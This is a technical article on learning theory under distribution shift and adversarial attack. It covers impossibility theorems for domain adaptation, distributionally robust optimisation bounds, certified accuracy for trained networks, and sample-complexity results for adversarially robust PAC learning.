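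The three-part bound applies to any classifier, however the learner found it. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learner can succeed in general when the discrepancy or λ is large, even if it studies the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a classifier. The learner may use any number of labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and may return any classifier. One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough for success, and the other shows the same for covariate shift and a small discrepancy. In both cases, there are distributions P and Q such that every learner, whatever its sample sizes, faces some labelling for which its error on Q is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

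For the small-discrepancy case, they interleave the training and test inputs among 2,000 numbered points along a line. The training distribution P is uniform over the 1,000 odd-numbered points, which are all negative, and the test distribution Q is uniform over the 1,000 even-numbered ones. Any interval contains almost as many odd points as even ones, so the discrepancy for thresholds is 0.001. The even points may be all negative or all positive. The covariate shift assumption holds in both cases, because P and Q have no input in common, and the learner receives the same data. Each answer it gives for a test point is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, and at least one is 1/2 or more.

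The discrepancy does not indicate the failure here, but λ differs between the two labellings. If the even points are negative, λ is 0. If they are positive, λ is 0.999, because a threshold can classify the last test point correctly without misclassifying any training points, but each further test point it gets right means getting one more training point wrong.

A small λ does not guarantee a low test error, as an example with two inputs shows. Let P always produce the input 1, labelled negative, and let Q always produce the input 2. A threshold at 1.5 classifies 2 as positive and a threshold at 3 classifies it as negative, and both fit the training data perfectly. So λ is 0 whichever label is correct for 2, but the learner has to guess which it is. The discrepancy is 1 because the two thresholds always agree under P and always disagree under Q.

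P and Q do not overlap in these examples, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the result would be much the same if P gave the test inputs a very small probability. If that probability were one in a million, a training sample of 60,000 would have only about a 6% chance of containing any of them.

They also show that a learner can't tell from its data whether reweighting will help or, as in the previous section's example, do harm. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with negative labels from 0.05 to 0.15 and positive labels elsewhere. All test inputs lie below 0.05. A learner that ignores the test inputs will put its threshold near 0.15, where the training error is lowest, and will call every test input negative. A learner that reweights the training data to resemble the test inputs will call them all positive. The learner sees the same data whether or not the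 labels below 0.05 have flipped at test time, but reweighting lowers the error from 1 to 0 if they haven't and raises it from 0 to 1 if they have.

The three-part bound shows that a small discrepancy and a small λ together suffice, even without assuming covariate shift. The theorems show that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. This matters under attack because the attacker influences both the discrepancy and λ by choosing Q.

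### When the training data cover every test input

If labels stay the same and Q is at most twice as dense as P anywhere, the error on Q is at most twice the error on P. This bound helps only a learner that can reach a low error on P. Ben-David and Urner (2012) found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that if the learner knows only that some classifier in a small class is perfect on Q, the number of examples it needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

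Suppose, for example, that a random half of all possible inputs are positive and the rest are negative. The training distribution P is uniform over all inputs, and the test distribution Q is uniform over either the positive half or the negative half, so Q is at most twice as dense as P. The class contains two classifiers, "always positive" and "always negative", and one of them is perfect on Q. To find out which, the learner needs a test input that also appears in its labelled training sample. By the birthday paradox, such an overlap becomes likely only when the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of possible inputs.

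Ben-David shows that achieving an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) labelled and unlabelled examples in total, where N is the number of possible inputs. With ε = δ = 0.1 and a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 examples. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, it is more than 10^117. Most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are often easy to collect, but an attacker has no reason to supply them in advance.

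The dependence on N disappears if we assume that labels rarely change between neighbouring inputs. The learner can then give each test input the label of its nearest training example, and Ben-David describes a bound for this method that assumes a limit on the density ratio. But in k dimensions, the part of the bound that depends on the sample size m shrinks only as m^(−1/(k+1)). For images with 784 pixels, halving that part takes 2^785 times as much data.

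### Representations do not escape the problem

Many practical methods first convert each input into a representation, a list of features that should mean the same thing in training and at test time, and then train a classifier on those features. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for such methods. The theorem assumes that the learner knows P exactly, so there is no sampling error. It compares the learner's representation with a constant one, which maps every input to the same value, so the classifier must give every input the same answer.

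If the learner's representation does better than the constant one on some test distribution outside the range of P, it does strictly worse on many other test distributions. This is because a representation can beat the constant one only by leading to a different answer on some unfamiliar input, and the training data doesn't determine the label of that input. If the constant answer is correct there, the learner's representation does worse than the constant one on a test distribution concentrated on that input.

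Ruan and colleagues also found that it would be enough for the features to still determine the best prediction, and to take the same range of values under every distribution the model may face. Designing features with the second property requires some knowledge of those distributions, which an attacker can withhold.

### What a useful bound needs

A model can avoid errors by always abstaining, or avoid abstaining by always answering "negative". Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that the challenge is to keep both errors and abstentions low. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit errors on Q without letting the model abstain on most inputs from P. The failures above imply that any such guarantee needs a link between training labels and test labels, and either a limit on where the attacker can put probability or an option for the model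 to abstain.

Without a link between the labels of P and Q, the other two conditions don't help. As in the earlier argument about λ, suppose that Q has the same inputs as P, and that its labels are either the same as P's or reversed. The model may abstain, but every answer it gives is wrong in one of the two cases, so if it answers a fraction a of the inputs, its error is at least a/2 in one of them. To guarantee an error of at most 1%, it would have to refuse at least 98% of ordinary inputs.

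The next example keeps the link but drops both the limit and abstention. Kalai and Kanade consider classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line through the origin. The training inputs are a point u and its opposite −u, and one of these classifiers labels every point in the plane correctly. An attacker submits v and −v, which lie in another direction. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so a learner that must answer can do no better than guess, even though the correct classifier belongs to a class with a VC dimension of only 2.

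Restoring either condition makes a guarantee possible, at least for thresholds. With 1,000 training examples, the learned threshold has an average error of 0.0005 on P. If the attacker can make Q at most ten times as dense as P, the average error on Q is at most 0.005, even if the attacker has seen the threshold. The density limit must be strict enough for the model's error. If the error on P is 5%, a density ratio of 20 lets the attacker raise the error on Q to 100%. Alternatively, the learner can abstain on inputs between the highest negative and the lowest positive training example. It then makes no errors on any test set and abstains on about 0.2% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker who chooses only inputs in that gap can make it abstain on all of them.

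## What can be guaranteed if the attacker's distribution must stay close to the training data?

The previous section ended with an attacker who could make Q at most ten times as dense as P. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) works with limits of this kind. The defender picks a measure of distance between distributions and a radius r, and then looks for the classifier whose worst error within that radius is smallest:

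minimise over h: the maximum of err(h, Q) over all Q within distance r of P.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, trace the approach to Scarf's 1958 paper on inventory management. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, describe it as a game in which the learner chooses a model and the attacker then chooses Q, knowing both the model and P.

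Seeing the model does not help the attacker beat the guarantee, because the maximum covers every Q within the radius, including the one that best exploits this model. Only the estimate of err(h, P) involves chance. A held-out test set gives an upper bound on err(h, P) with probability 1 − δ, and the bound for Q then follows by arithmetic. The result therefore holds for every Q in the attack class at once, which is necessary when the attacker can choose Q after seeing the model.

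The density ratio also multiplies any uncertainty about err(h, P). Suppose a model errs on 1% of 10,000 held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, its error on P is at most 2.2% with 95% confidence. If the attacker's density ratio is at most 10, the defender can therefore guarantee an error of at most 22%, not the 10% obtained by multiplying the held-out error alone.

### The worst error for each budget

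Let ε = err(h, P) and q = err(h, Q). The attacker does best by moving probability from inputs the model gets right to inputs it gets wrong. The distance measure determines how much probability the attacker can move.

- **Density ratio at most Λ.** As in the previous section, the error on Q is at most Λε. The attacker reaches this limit by making every misclassified input Λ times as likely. With ε = 0.01 and Λ = 10, the worst error is 10%.
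- **Total variation at most τ.** Total variation is half the L1 distance, so no set of inputs can gain more than τ in probability. For the misclassified inputs, this gives q ≤ ε + τ. With τ = 0.1, the worst error is 11%.
- **KL(Q‖P) at most κ.** This divergence compares test data with training data, unlike the KL term in PAC-Bayes bounds, which compares predictors. Sorting inputs into "model right" and "model wrong" cannot increase it. After sorting, P gives the two groups probabilities 1 − ε and ε, and Q gives them 1 − q and q. The worst error is therefore the q above ε that solves kl(q‖ε) = κ, where

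kl(q‖ε) = q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

The attacker reaches this q by making every misclassified input q/ε times as likely and scaling down the rest evenly. For a model with 1% error, the formula gives the following limits. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural.

| KL budget (nats) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst error on Q | 2.7% | 8% | 22% | 36% | 100% |

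The last budget is ln 100, the KL of a distribution that consists only of the model's mistakes.

Even harmless changes can move the test distribution 0.5 nats from P. Leaving out 39% of ordinary inputs and changing nothing else does so, as does shifting each of 100 independent, normally distributed features by a tenth of a standard deviation. A defender who wants the radius to cover such changes has to accept a worst case of 22%.

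In all three cases, the worst-case error depends on the model only through ε, and it never falls as ε rises. The classifier with the lowest error on P therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. With these budgets and a plain count of mistakes, the defender can use DRO to calculate the worst-case error, but it gives no reason to choose a different classifier.

### Moving inputs instead of reweighting them

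Suppose an attacker makes a barely visible change to every test photograph, and P never produces the altered versions. The density ratio and KL(Q‖P) are then infinite, and the total variation is 1. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance instead, because it accounts for how far the inputs have moved. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. For classification, the paper sets the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so inputs can move but every example keeps its label.

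A simple bound follows if the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that moving an example by a distance t changes its loss by at most L·t for some constant L. If the attacker moves examples from P by an average distance of w, the average loss therefore rises by at most L·w.

The 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, has no such constant because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two classes. In the example where the learner's threshold is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the attacker can move positive inputs from just above 0.51 to just below it, where their labels are still correct but the model misclassifies them. Moving all those within 0.01 of the threshold doubles the error from 1% to 2%, but shifts inputs by an average of only 0.00005 across the whole distribution. Moving all those within 0.1 raises the error to 11%, with an average shift of 0.005.

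No attacker who keeps the labels correct can do better with a budget of 0.005. To see this, we can use what Mehrabi and colleagues call the dual form of the problem. Instead of searching over all distributions, charge the attacker a price γ per unit of distance. The attacker then decides separately for each example whether a mistake is worth the cost of the move. For any price, the worst error is at most

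γw + the average over P of the attacker's best net gain,

and the lowest price-based limit equals the worst error. At a price of 10, it pays to move positive inputs within 0.1 of the threshold, for an average net gain of 0.05. Adding the 0.01 from existing mistakes and γw = 0.05 gives 0.11, the error that the attack achieved.

### Smoothing the 0-1 loss

Kumar and colleagues remove the jump by adding random noise to each input before the model classifies it. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs have similar distributions, so the model's chance of being right is similar for both. The two chances differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. Let ψ(t) be an upper limit on that distance for inputs a distance t apart, and let ψ be concave, so that it rises no faster as t grows. The average of ψ over all moves is then at most ψ of the average move. If W(P, Q) ≤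 w, the accuracy of the noisy classifier therefore falls by at most ψ(w).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(w) = erf(w/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. An average move of σ/4 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and an average move of σ lowers it by at most 38.

Noise with σ = 0.05 raises the threshold model's error on P from 1% to about 4.1%. An attacker who moves inputs by 0.005 on average can add at most 4.0 percentage points, so the error is guaranteed to be at most about 8.1%. The attack on the model without noise reached 11%. The noise therefore increases error on ordinary inputs but lowers the worst-case error.

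The budget limits the average change across inputs, so the attacker can divide it unevenly. Kumar and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves alone any image that the model already misclassifies or that would need a large change, and uses the budget on images that a small change would cause the model to misclassify. When each input has its own limit, as in the next section, the attacker cannot transfer unused budget from one input to another.

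The guarantee has a large gap because changing a label counts as an infinite distance. If 20% of ordinary messages are spam and the attacker raises the share to 30%, some probability has to move from one label to the other, so the Wasserstein distance is infinite. The same is true when an attacker submits one misclassified spam message over and over. The certificate therefore does not cover an attacker who sends more spam, even if every message is ordinary.

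### Certificates for trained networks

A certificate is a guarantee calculated for one trained model. Earlier Wasserstein certificates depended on Lipschitz constants, which are hard to compute and become extremely large for deep networks. In 2022, two groups produced certificates for large networks that don't need a Lipschitz constant.

Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.9% under any shift in hue and 87.1% under shifts in the balance of red, green and blue on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These figures do not fall as the shift grows, because the defender adds random noise that hides the property the attacker may change. For hue, the defender rotates the colours of each image by a random angle, so any earlier rotation by the attacker makes no difference. For arbitrary changes to pixels, the certified accuracy falls as the attacker's budget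 grows, but it was still well above the accuracy of an undefended network under attack. Calculating a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

Weber and colleagues used the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. Its square is 1 minus the average of √(Q(x, y)/P(x, y)) over examples from P. For a radius ρ with ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε, they prove that

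q ≤ ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.01, the limit is 5.7% at a radius of 0.1, 25% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.95. No tighter limit is possible, because an attacker can reach this one by reweighting the model's mistakes, as with KL. The defender needs only the model's error rate on held-out data.

This made it practical to certify an EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Weber and colleagues report that this was the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind at that scale. They also certified networks for CIFAR-10, for Yelp reviews and for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. All these certificates hold with 99% probability over the held-out sample.

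To check the certificates, Weber and colleagues drew 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The measured errors stayed within the limits, usually by a wide margin, as expected when the changes aren't chosen to find the worst mix. A harder test used handwritten digits, with 0–4 in green and 5–9 in red during training and the colours swapped at test time. A network that had learned to rely on colour made no mistakes on the training distribution and failed on the swapped digits. When Weber and colleagues mixed original and swapped digits, the certificate was close to the measured error. This is because, with ε = 0 and a share s of swapped digits, the formula gives exactly s, which is the error of a model that gets every swapped digit wrong.

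### Training against the worst case

The 2022 certificates apply to existing models. Training a network to withstand the worst Q adds another problem, because the learner has only the sample S and must centre the radius on S instead of P. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Wasserstein DRO suffers from robust overfitting, where training past a certain point makes the network less accurate on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, against an attack that could change each pixel by 8 steps out of 255, accuracy with Wasserstein DRO peaked at 53.2% and ended at 46.6%. With adversarial training, which uses altered copies of the training images, it fell from 52.9% to 45.2%.

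Liu and colleagues attributed this to sampling error and added a KL budget to account for it. The attacker may first move the training examples within a Wasserstein radius and then reweight them within the KL budget. With this change, accuracy under attack peaked at 52.0% and ended at 48.6%. The final accuracy was higher than with plain Wasserstein DRO but the peak was lower, so a defender who can stop training when accuracy peaks gains nothing on this measure.

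They also prove that the worst-case training loss bounds the loss on attacked test data. The guarantee fails with probability at most e^(−γn)(4/η)^m, where γ is the KL budget, n is the number of training examples and m is the number of balls of radius η needed to cover all possible inputs. With their γ of 0.1, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a ball radius of about 0.016, this limit is below 1 only if m is under about 900. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that the images vary in about 26 independent directions. Covering a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 would take roughly 10^39 such balls. The theorem therefore probably guarantees nothing for the networks in the experiment, and the results show only how those networks performed against particular attacks.

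*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) improves the bound for a Wasserstein radius w around the sample. The Lipschitz bound assumes that the loss can keep rising at its steepest rate, although many losses level off. Chu instead plots the most that any training example's loss can rise against the distance the example moves, then takes the lowest concave curve that lies on or above this plot. The height of that curve at w is an upper bound on the rise in average loss.

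This works even for the 0-1 loss if an attacker has to move each correctly classified training example by at least m to make the model get it wrong. The plot is then 0 up to m and 1 from there on, so the concave curve rises in a straight line to 1 at m. The error is therefore at most err(h, S) + w/m. With m = 0.1 and w = 0.005, the attacker can add at most 5 percentage points to the error.

Chu also shows that no guarantee is possible for the squared error of a linear model if the budget limits only the average distance that examples move. For any budget w above zero, the attacker can move a share s of the examples by w/s each, which adds about w²/s to the loss. Since the attacker can make s as small as desired, the worst loss is infinite. A budget on the average squared distance prevents this.

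A guarantee around the sample does not automatically extend to P. In k dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between the sample and P shrinks only as n^(−1/k) once k exceeds 2, which is hopeless for images. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, avoid this rate by tracking average losses instead of the distance itself. They bound a model's excess loss on Q, compared with the best possible model for Q. Leaving out sampling error and a term that is the same for every method, the bounds are:

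- plain training: L·W(P, Q)
- DRO with radius r: L·(W(P, Q) − r) + penalty(r), where the first term is zero if r exceeds the distance.

The penalty is the most that a shift of size r can add to the loss of the model that is best on P. It is at most L·r, so the DRO bound is never larger than the other bound when r ≤ W(P, Q). Increasing r beyond W(P, Q) raises the penalty with no further benefit. If there is no shift, DRO incurs the penalty without any benefit.

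However, a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller loss. In an example from Li and colleagues, the learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. Plain training and DRO with any radius below 1 both pick x = 1. The penalty equals r, and the two bounds are also equal.

Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, in which the defender sets a tolerable loss on the training data and then minimises how fast the loss can grow with distance from that data. With a tolerance of 0.1, robust satisficing gives x = 0.9. Its loss is then 0.35 if z rises to 1.5 and 0.55 if z falls to 0.5, while plain training has a loss of 0.5 in both cases. So robust satisficing helps a defender who knows the direction of the shift, such as a retailer who expects demand to rise. Li and colleagues find that DRO does better when the defender knows the size of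 the shift but not its direction, though an attacker has no reason to reveal either.

### Who sets the radius?

Spammers do not limit how far their messages diverge from last year's mail. If they can repeat one misclassified message as often as they like, they can push the test distribution beyond any radius at which the guarantee is useful. The defender also cannot easily measure the radius from test inputs. Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data largely an open problem, and an attacker can change Q after the measurement. Choosing a very large radius to be safe makes the guarantee vacuous. These distances also treat harmless and harmful changes alike, as the example of the 100 drifting features showed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a distance fixed in advance may be unsuitable for subtler changes, such as changes in weather or facial expressions.

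The approach can be defended on the grounds that some systems limit the attacker's share of traffic, even though they don't limit what each input contains. For example, a service might verify its users and cap the number of requests from each. If attackers control at most a share s of the requests and the rest come from P, then Q = (1 − s)P + sA, where A can be any distribution. The total variation distance between P and Q is at most s, and the error is at most (1 − s)ε + s. With ε = 0.01 and s = 0.1, that is 10.9%. This bound on the error holds even if the attackers see the model, invent new kinds of input and repeat the same one forever.

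KL(Q‖P) and the density ratio are infinite if A contains even one input that P never produces, so neither can express a limit on traffic. The Hellinger distance can, but a radius large enough to include every mixture the limit allows also includes worse distributions, which weakens the guarantee to 16.8%. Total variation matches the limit almost exactly, and the defender can set s by counting accounts instead of comparing distributions of images or text.

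This guarantee depends on the cap, which fails if attackers can easily open new accounts. It also limits only the average error over all requests. For a service that ranks products by predicted ratings, a few bad predictions among many good ones may be tolerable, so limiting the average is appropriate. But a malware scanner with an average error of 10.9% could let through every file the attackers send.

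## What can be guaranteed if each input can be altered only in known ways?

Robust PAC learning limits the change to each input, whereas the Wasserstein budget in the previous section limits the average change across all inputs. The defender specifies a perturbation set U(x) for every input x, containing the versions the attacker may submit in place of x. For photographs, U(x) often consists of all images in which no pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in x by more than a few steps out of 255.

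Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, defines the robust error of a classifier h as the probability that h gets some version of a random input wrong:

rob(h, P) = the probability, for (x, y) drawn from P, that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x).

Robust error is also the worst ordinary error over a class of test distributions. Suppose an attacker creates a test distribution Q by replacing each draw x from P with a version in U(x) and keeping the label y. The classifier h can err on the replacement only if U(x) contains a version that it gets wrong, so err(h, Q) ≤ rob(h, P). An attacker who knows h can choose such a version whenever one exists, which makes the two errors equal. A bound on robust error therefore also bounds err(h, Q) for every such Q, even if the attacker has seen the model.

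In the earlier example, the threshold is 0.51, the true boundary is 0.5, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the attacker can move each input by at most 0.005, the classifier fails on positive inputs between 0.5 and 0.515, so its robust error is 1.5%. When the 0.005 limit applied only to the average move, the attacker could raise the error to 11%.

The definition treats the original label as correct for every version of an input, even one that has crossed the true boundary. A threshold at 0.5 makes no ordinary errors, but the attacker can push any input within 0.005 of it to the other side. Its robust error is therefore 1%, and no other threshold has a lower one. The learner can aim only for the lowest robust error that any classifier in the class achieves, which is zero in the realisable case.

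### When robust training fails

The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training example, the learner searches for the altered version on which the current model does worst and updates the model on that version. This approximates a robust trainer, an algorithm that returns the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Ordinary learning theory suggests this should work, because for a class with finite VC dimension d, a classifier that fits a large enough sample also does well on P.

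Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that robust training can fail even when d = 1. For a sample of n examples, their construction uses 3n inputs, all positive, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. There is one classifier for every choice of n of these inputs. It wrongly labels one altered version of each chosen input negative, and labels everything else positive. No two classifiers label the same version negative. The VC dimension is 1 because two versions labelled negative by the same classifier get the same label from every classifier, while two labelled negative by different classifiers are never both negative.

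Let P be uniform over 2n of the inputs. The classifier whose weak spots all lie at the other n inputs has a robust error of zero. But the learner sees at most n of the 2n inputs, and it cannot tell the rest from the n inputs that P never produces. On average, at least half of the weak spots of any classifier it picks will therefore be at inputs that P produces. The expected robust error is then at least 1/4, and the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every n into a single class with d = 1 for which no sample size is enough.

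This failure affects every proper learner, meaning one that must return a classifier from the class. An improper learner may return any classifier, so it can use a majority vote among three different classifiers from the construction, even though the vote is not in the class. The vote makes no robust errors and is positive everywhere, because no two of the three classifiers label the same version negative.

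Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension d and every U. Their learner also takes a vote, but its sample size was of order d·d*/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the robust error to be reached. The dual VC dimension d* is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible combination of labels occurs on some input. It is always below 2^(d+1) but can come close, so for d = 10 the product d·d* can be as large as 20,470. The learner also had to call the robust trainer about n^d times, or 10^30 times for d = 10 and n = 1,000.

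### A vote among robustly trained classifiers

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) removes the factor d* from the sample size. Its learner uses bagging, a standard method from the 1990s, which draws many random samples with replacement from the training data, runs the robust trainer on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors. In the realisable case, the learner's robust error is at most of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ.

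Voting helps because it limits what an attacker gains by moving after training. Suppose first that the attacker must choose a version of each input before the training sample is drawn. Robust training is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d, and the trainer makes no errors on its sample. For most inputs, therefore, only a small share of the possible training samples lead to a classifier that errs on the chosen version. An attacker who sees a single trained classifier can do much better by searching for versions that this classifier gets wrong. But to defeat a vote, the attacker needs one version that about half of the classifiers get wrong. If the vote is over all possible samples, the best version to try does not depend on which sample the learner drew, so seeing the sample gives no advantage. The learner has only one sample, so bagging imitates fresh samples by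 redrawing from it.

A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published an independent proof that also gives the best possible rate in the agnostic case. According to their disclosure, the main ideas emerged from a long exchange between the two researchers and the AI models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. The sample sizes are

- of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realisable case, to reach a robust error of ε, and
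- of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, to come within ε of the best robust error in the class.

Both hold for every U. If U(x) contains only x itself, the problem reduces to ordinary learning, for which theorists had already proved that no learner can succeed with fewer examples, apart from a constant factor. In this worst-case sense, robust learning requires no more data than ordinary learning.

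### The proof, step by step

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. For every subset A of the n training examples, the learner runs the robust trainer on A to get a classifier h_A. The final classifier is a majority vote over all 2^n of these classifiers. The name comes from an equivalent description, in which the learner tosses a coin for each example to decide whether it goes into A.

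In the realisable case, the leave-one-out test builds the vote from n − 1 examples and checks it on every version of the remaining example i. The test is repeated for each example, and q is the number of examples for which the vote gets some version wrong. The aim is to show that q is at most 60d, however large n is. For each of the q failures, Hanneke and Shaeiri fix one version z_i in U(x_i) that the vote got wrong and call it a witness.

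The first counting step shows that many subsets give classifiers with many errors. Half of all subsets omit example i, and only their classifiers voted on z_i. Since the vote was wrong, at least half of these classifiers were wrong on z_i, which is at least a quarter of all 2^n classifiers. The same holds for each witness, so on average a classifier h_A is wrong on at least q/4 of the q witnesses. So at least one subset in sixteen gives a classifier that is wrong on at least q/5 witnesses. If fewer did, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.

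The second counting step shows that no single pattern of errors can occur very often. A pattern records which of the q witnesses a classifier gets wrong. A class with VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns on q points when q is at least d. At least 2^n/16 subsets lead to patterns with at least q/5 errors, so some such pattern comes from at least 2^n/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets.

Robust training, however, limits which subsets those can be. If example i is in A, then h_A is right on every version of it, including z_i. A subset that leads to the pattern must therefore omit every example whose witness the pattern has wrong. There are at least q/5 of these, and only 2^(n − q/5) subsets omit them all. Comparing the two counts gives

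2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. With d = 1 and q = 60, for example, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, a contradiction. The same calculation rules out q ≥ 60d for every larger d.

A fresh example from P is interchangeable with the one left out, so the expected robust error of a vote built from n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. With n = 60,000 and d = 10, the bound is 1%. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, the learner builds a vote from the first t examples for each of many values of t, then takes a majority of those votes.

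The proof uses the perturbation sets only once, where robust training guarantees that h_A is right on every version of the examples in A, so the bound does not depend on the sets' size or shape. Earlier bounds for perturbation sets with at most k members grew with ln k.

In the agnostic case, this step fails, because the best classifier may err even on examples it was trained on. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of positive votes as a score and use part of the data to choose the cut-off between negative and positive. If R* is the best robust error in the class, the robust error of the result is at most

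R* + C( √(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ),

where C is a constant. When R* is close to zero, the square root nearly vanishes and the learner needs hardly more data than in the realisable case. Montasser's method also works in the agnostic case, but with an extra factor of ln² n under the square root.

### How many times the learner must train

Running a robust trainer on all 2^n subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of them is enough. The number needed grows in proportion to d*, as it does for Montasser's bagging. The training runs do not depend on each other, so they can be done in parallel.

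Montasser proved that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for a learner that can access the class only through a robust trainer. For every d there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls to the trainer can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples it has. This happens because, for any group of fewer than d* classifiers from such a class, there are two inputs that have opposite correct labels but get the same label as each other from every classifier in the group. The learner therefore cannot determine which input is positive, however it combines the classifiers.

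For d = 20, this means more than two million training runs. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three trained classifiers achieves the best possible rate. The number of runs grows exponentially in d only for some classes. For linear classifiers d* equals d, and for many other natural classes d* is polynomial in d.

### Easy data can become hard

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a result that seems to contradict the 2026 theorems. Its inputs have k numerical features and come from two Gaussian distributions, one for each label. The distributions are centred on opposite points θ and −θ, whose coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate is of order k^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to find a classifier with an error of at most 1%. But if an attacker can shift every feature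 by up to a small constant ε, the learner needs at least about ε²√k/ln k examples. With fewer, the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to 1/2.

A single example points roughly towards θ or −θ, but most of it is noise. When the classifier meets an ordinary new input, the noise in different features largely cancels. An attacker can instead shift each feature slightly in whichever direction favours the wrong class. The combined effect of these shifts is of order εk^(5/4), while the signal separating the two classes is of order k. Averaging n examples reduces both the noise in the learned direction and the attacker's effect by a factor of √n. The signal therefore outweighs the attacker's effect once n is of order ε²√k, which nearly matches the lower limit.

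The two results are compatible because one covers every distribution and the other covers only one kind of data. Linear classifiers with k features have a VC dimension of about k, so a guarantee for every distribution P requires on the order of k examples, with or without an attacker. For the data Schmidt and colleagues studied, one example is enough without an attacker, and roughly √k are enough with an attacker. So an attacker doesn't increase the number of examples needed for the hardest distributions, but can greatly increase the number needed for an easy one. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proves that, for this kind of data, one labelled example is enough even with an attacker if about √k unlabelled inputs are added.

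The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the data and the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every feature is −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values does not, because a small shift leaves the rounded value unchanged. Images of handwritten digits are similar because most pixels are nearly black or white. On these images, adding a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness known at the time against moderate attacks.

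### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting, which also affected the Wasserstein DRO networks in the previous section, is rare in ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named the effect and found it in adversarial training on four image datasets, even though the robust training error kept falling. The table gives the test error on attacked images, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255 (4 for ImageNet).

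| Images | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

These figures come from one attack, so the true robust error may be higher. When training was stopped near the lowest point, the original form of adversarial training matched later refinements, whose reported gains had also relied on early stopping. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the effect, and neither regularisation nor most kinds of data augmentation improved much on early stopping. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and averaging the network's weights only partly relieve.

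*Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions several proposed explanations for overfitting, based on the stability of training, its dynamics and the limited expressive power of networks. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a small two-layer network can fit its training data robustly and still have a low robust test error if the attacker's changes are small enough relative to the signal in the data.

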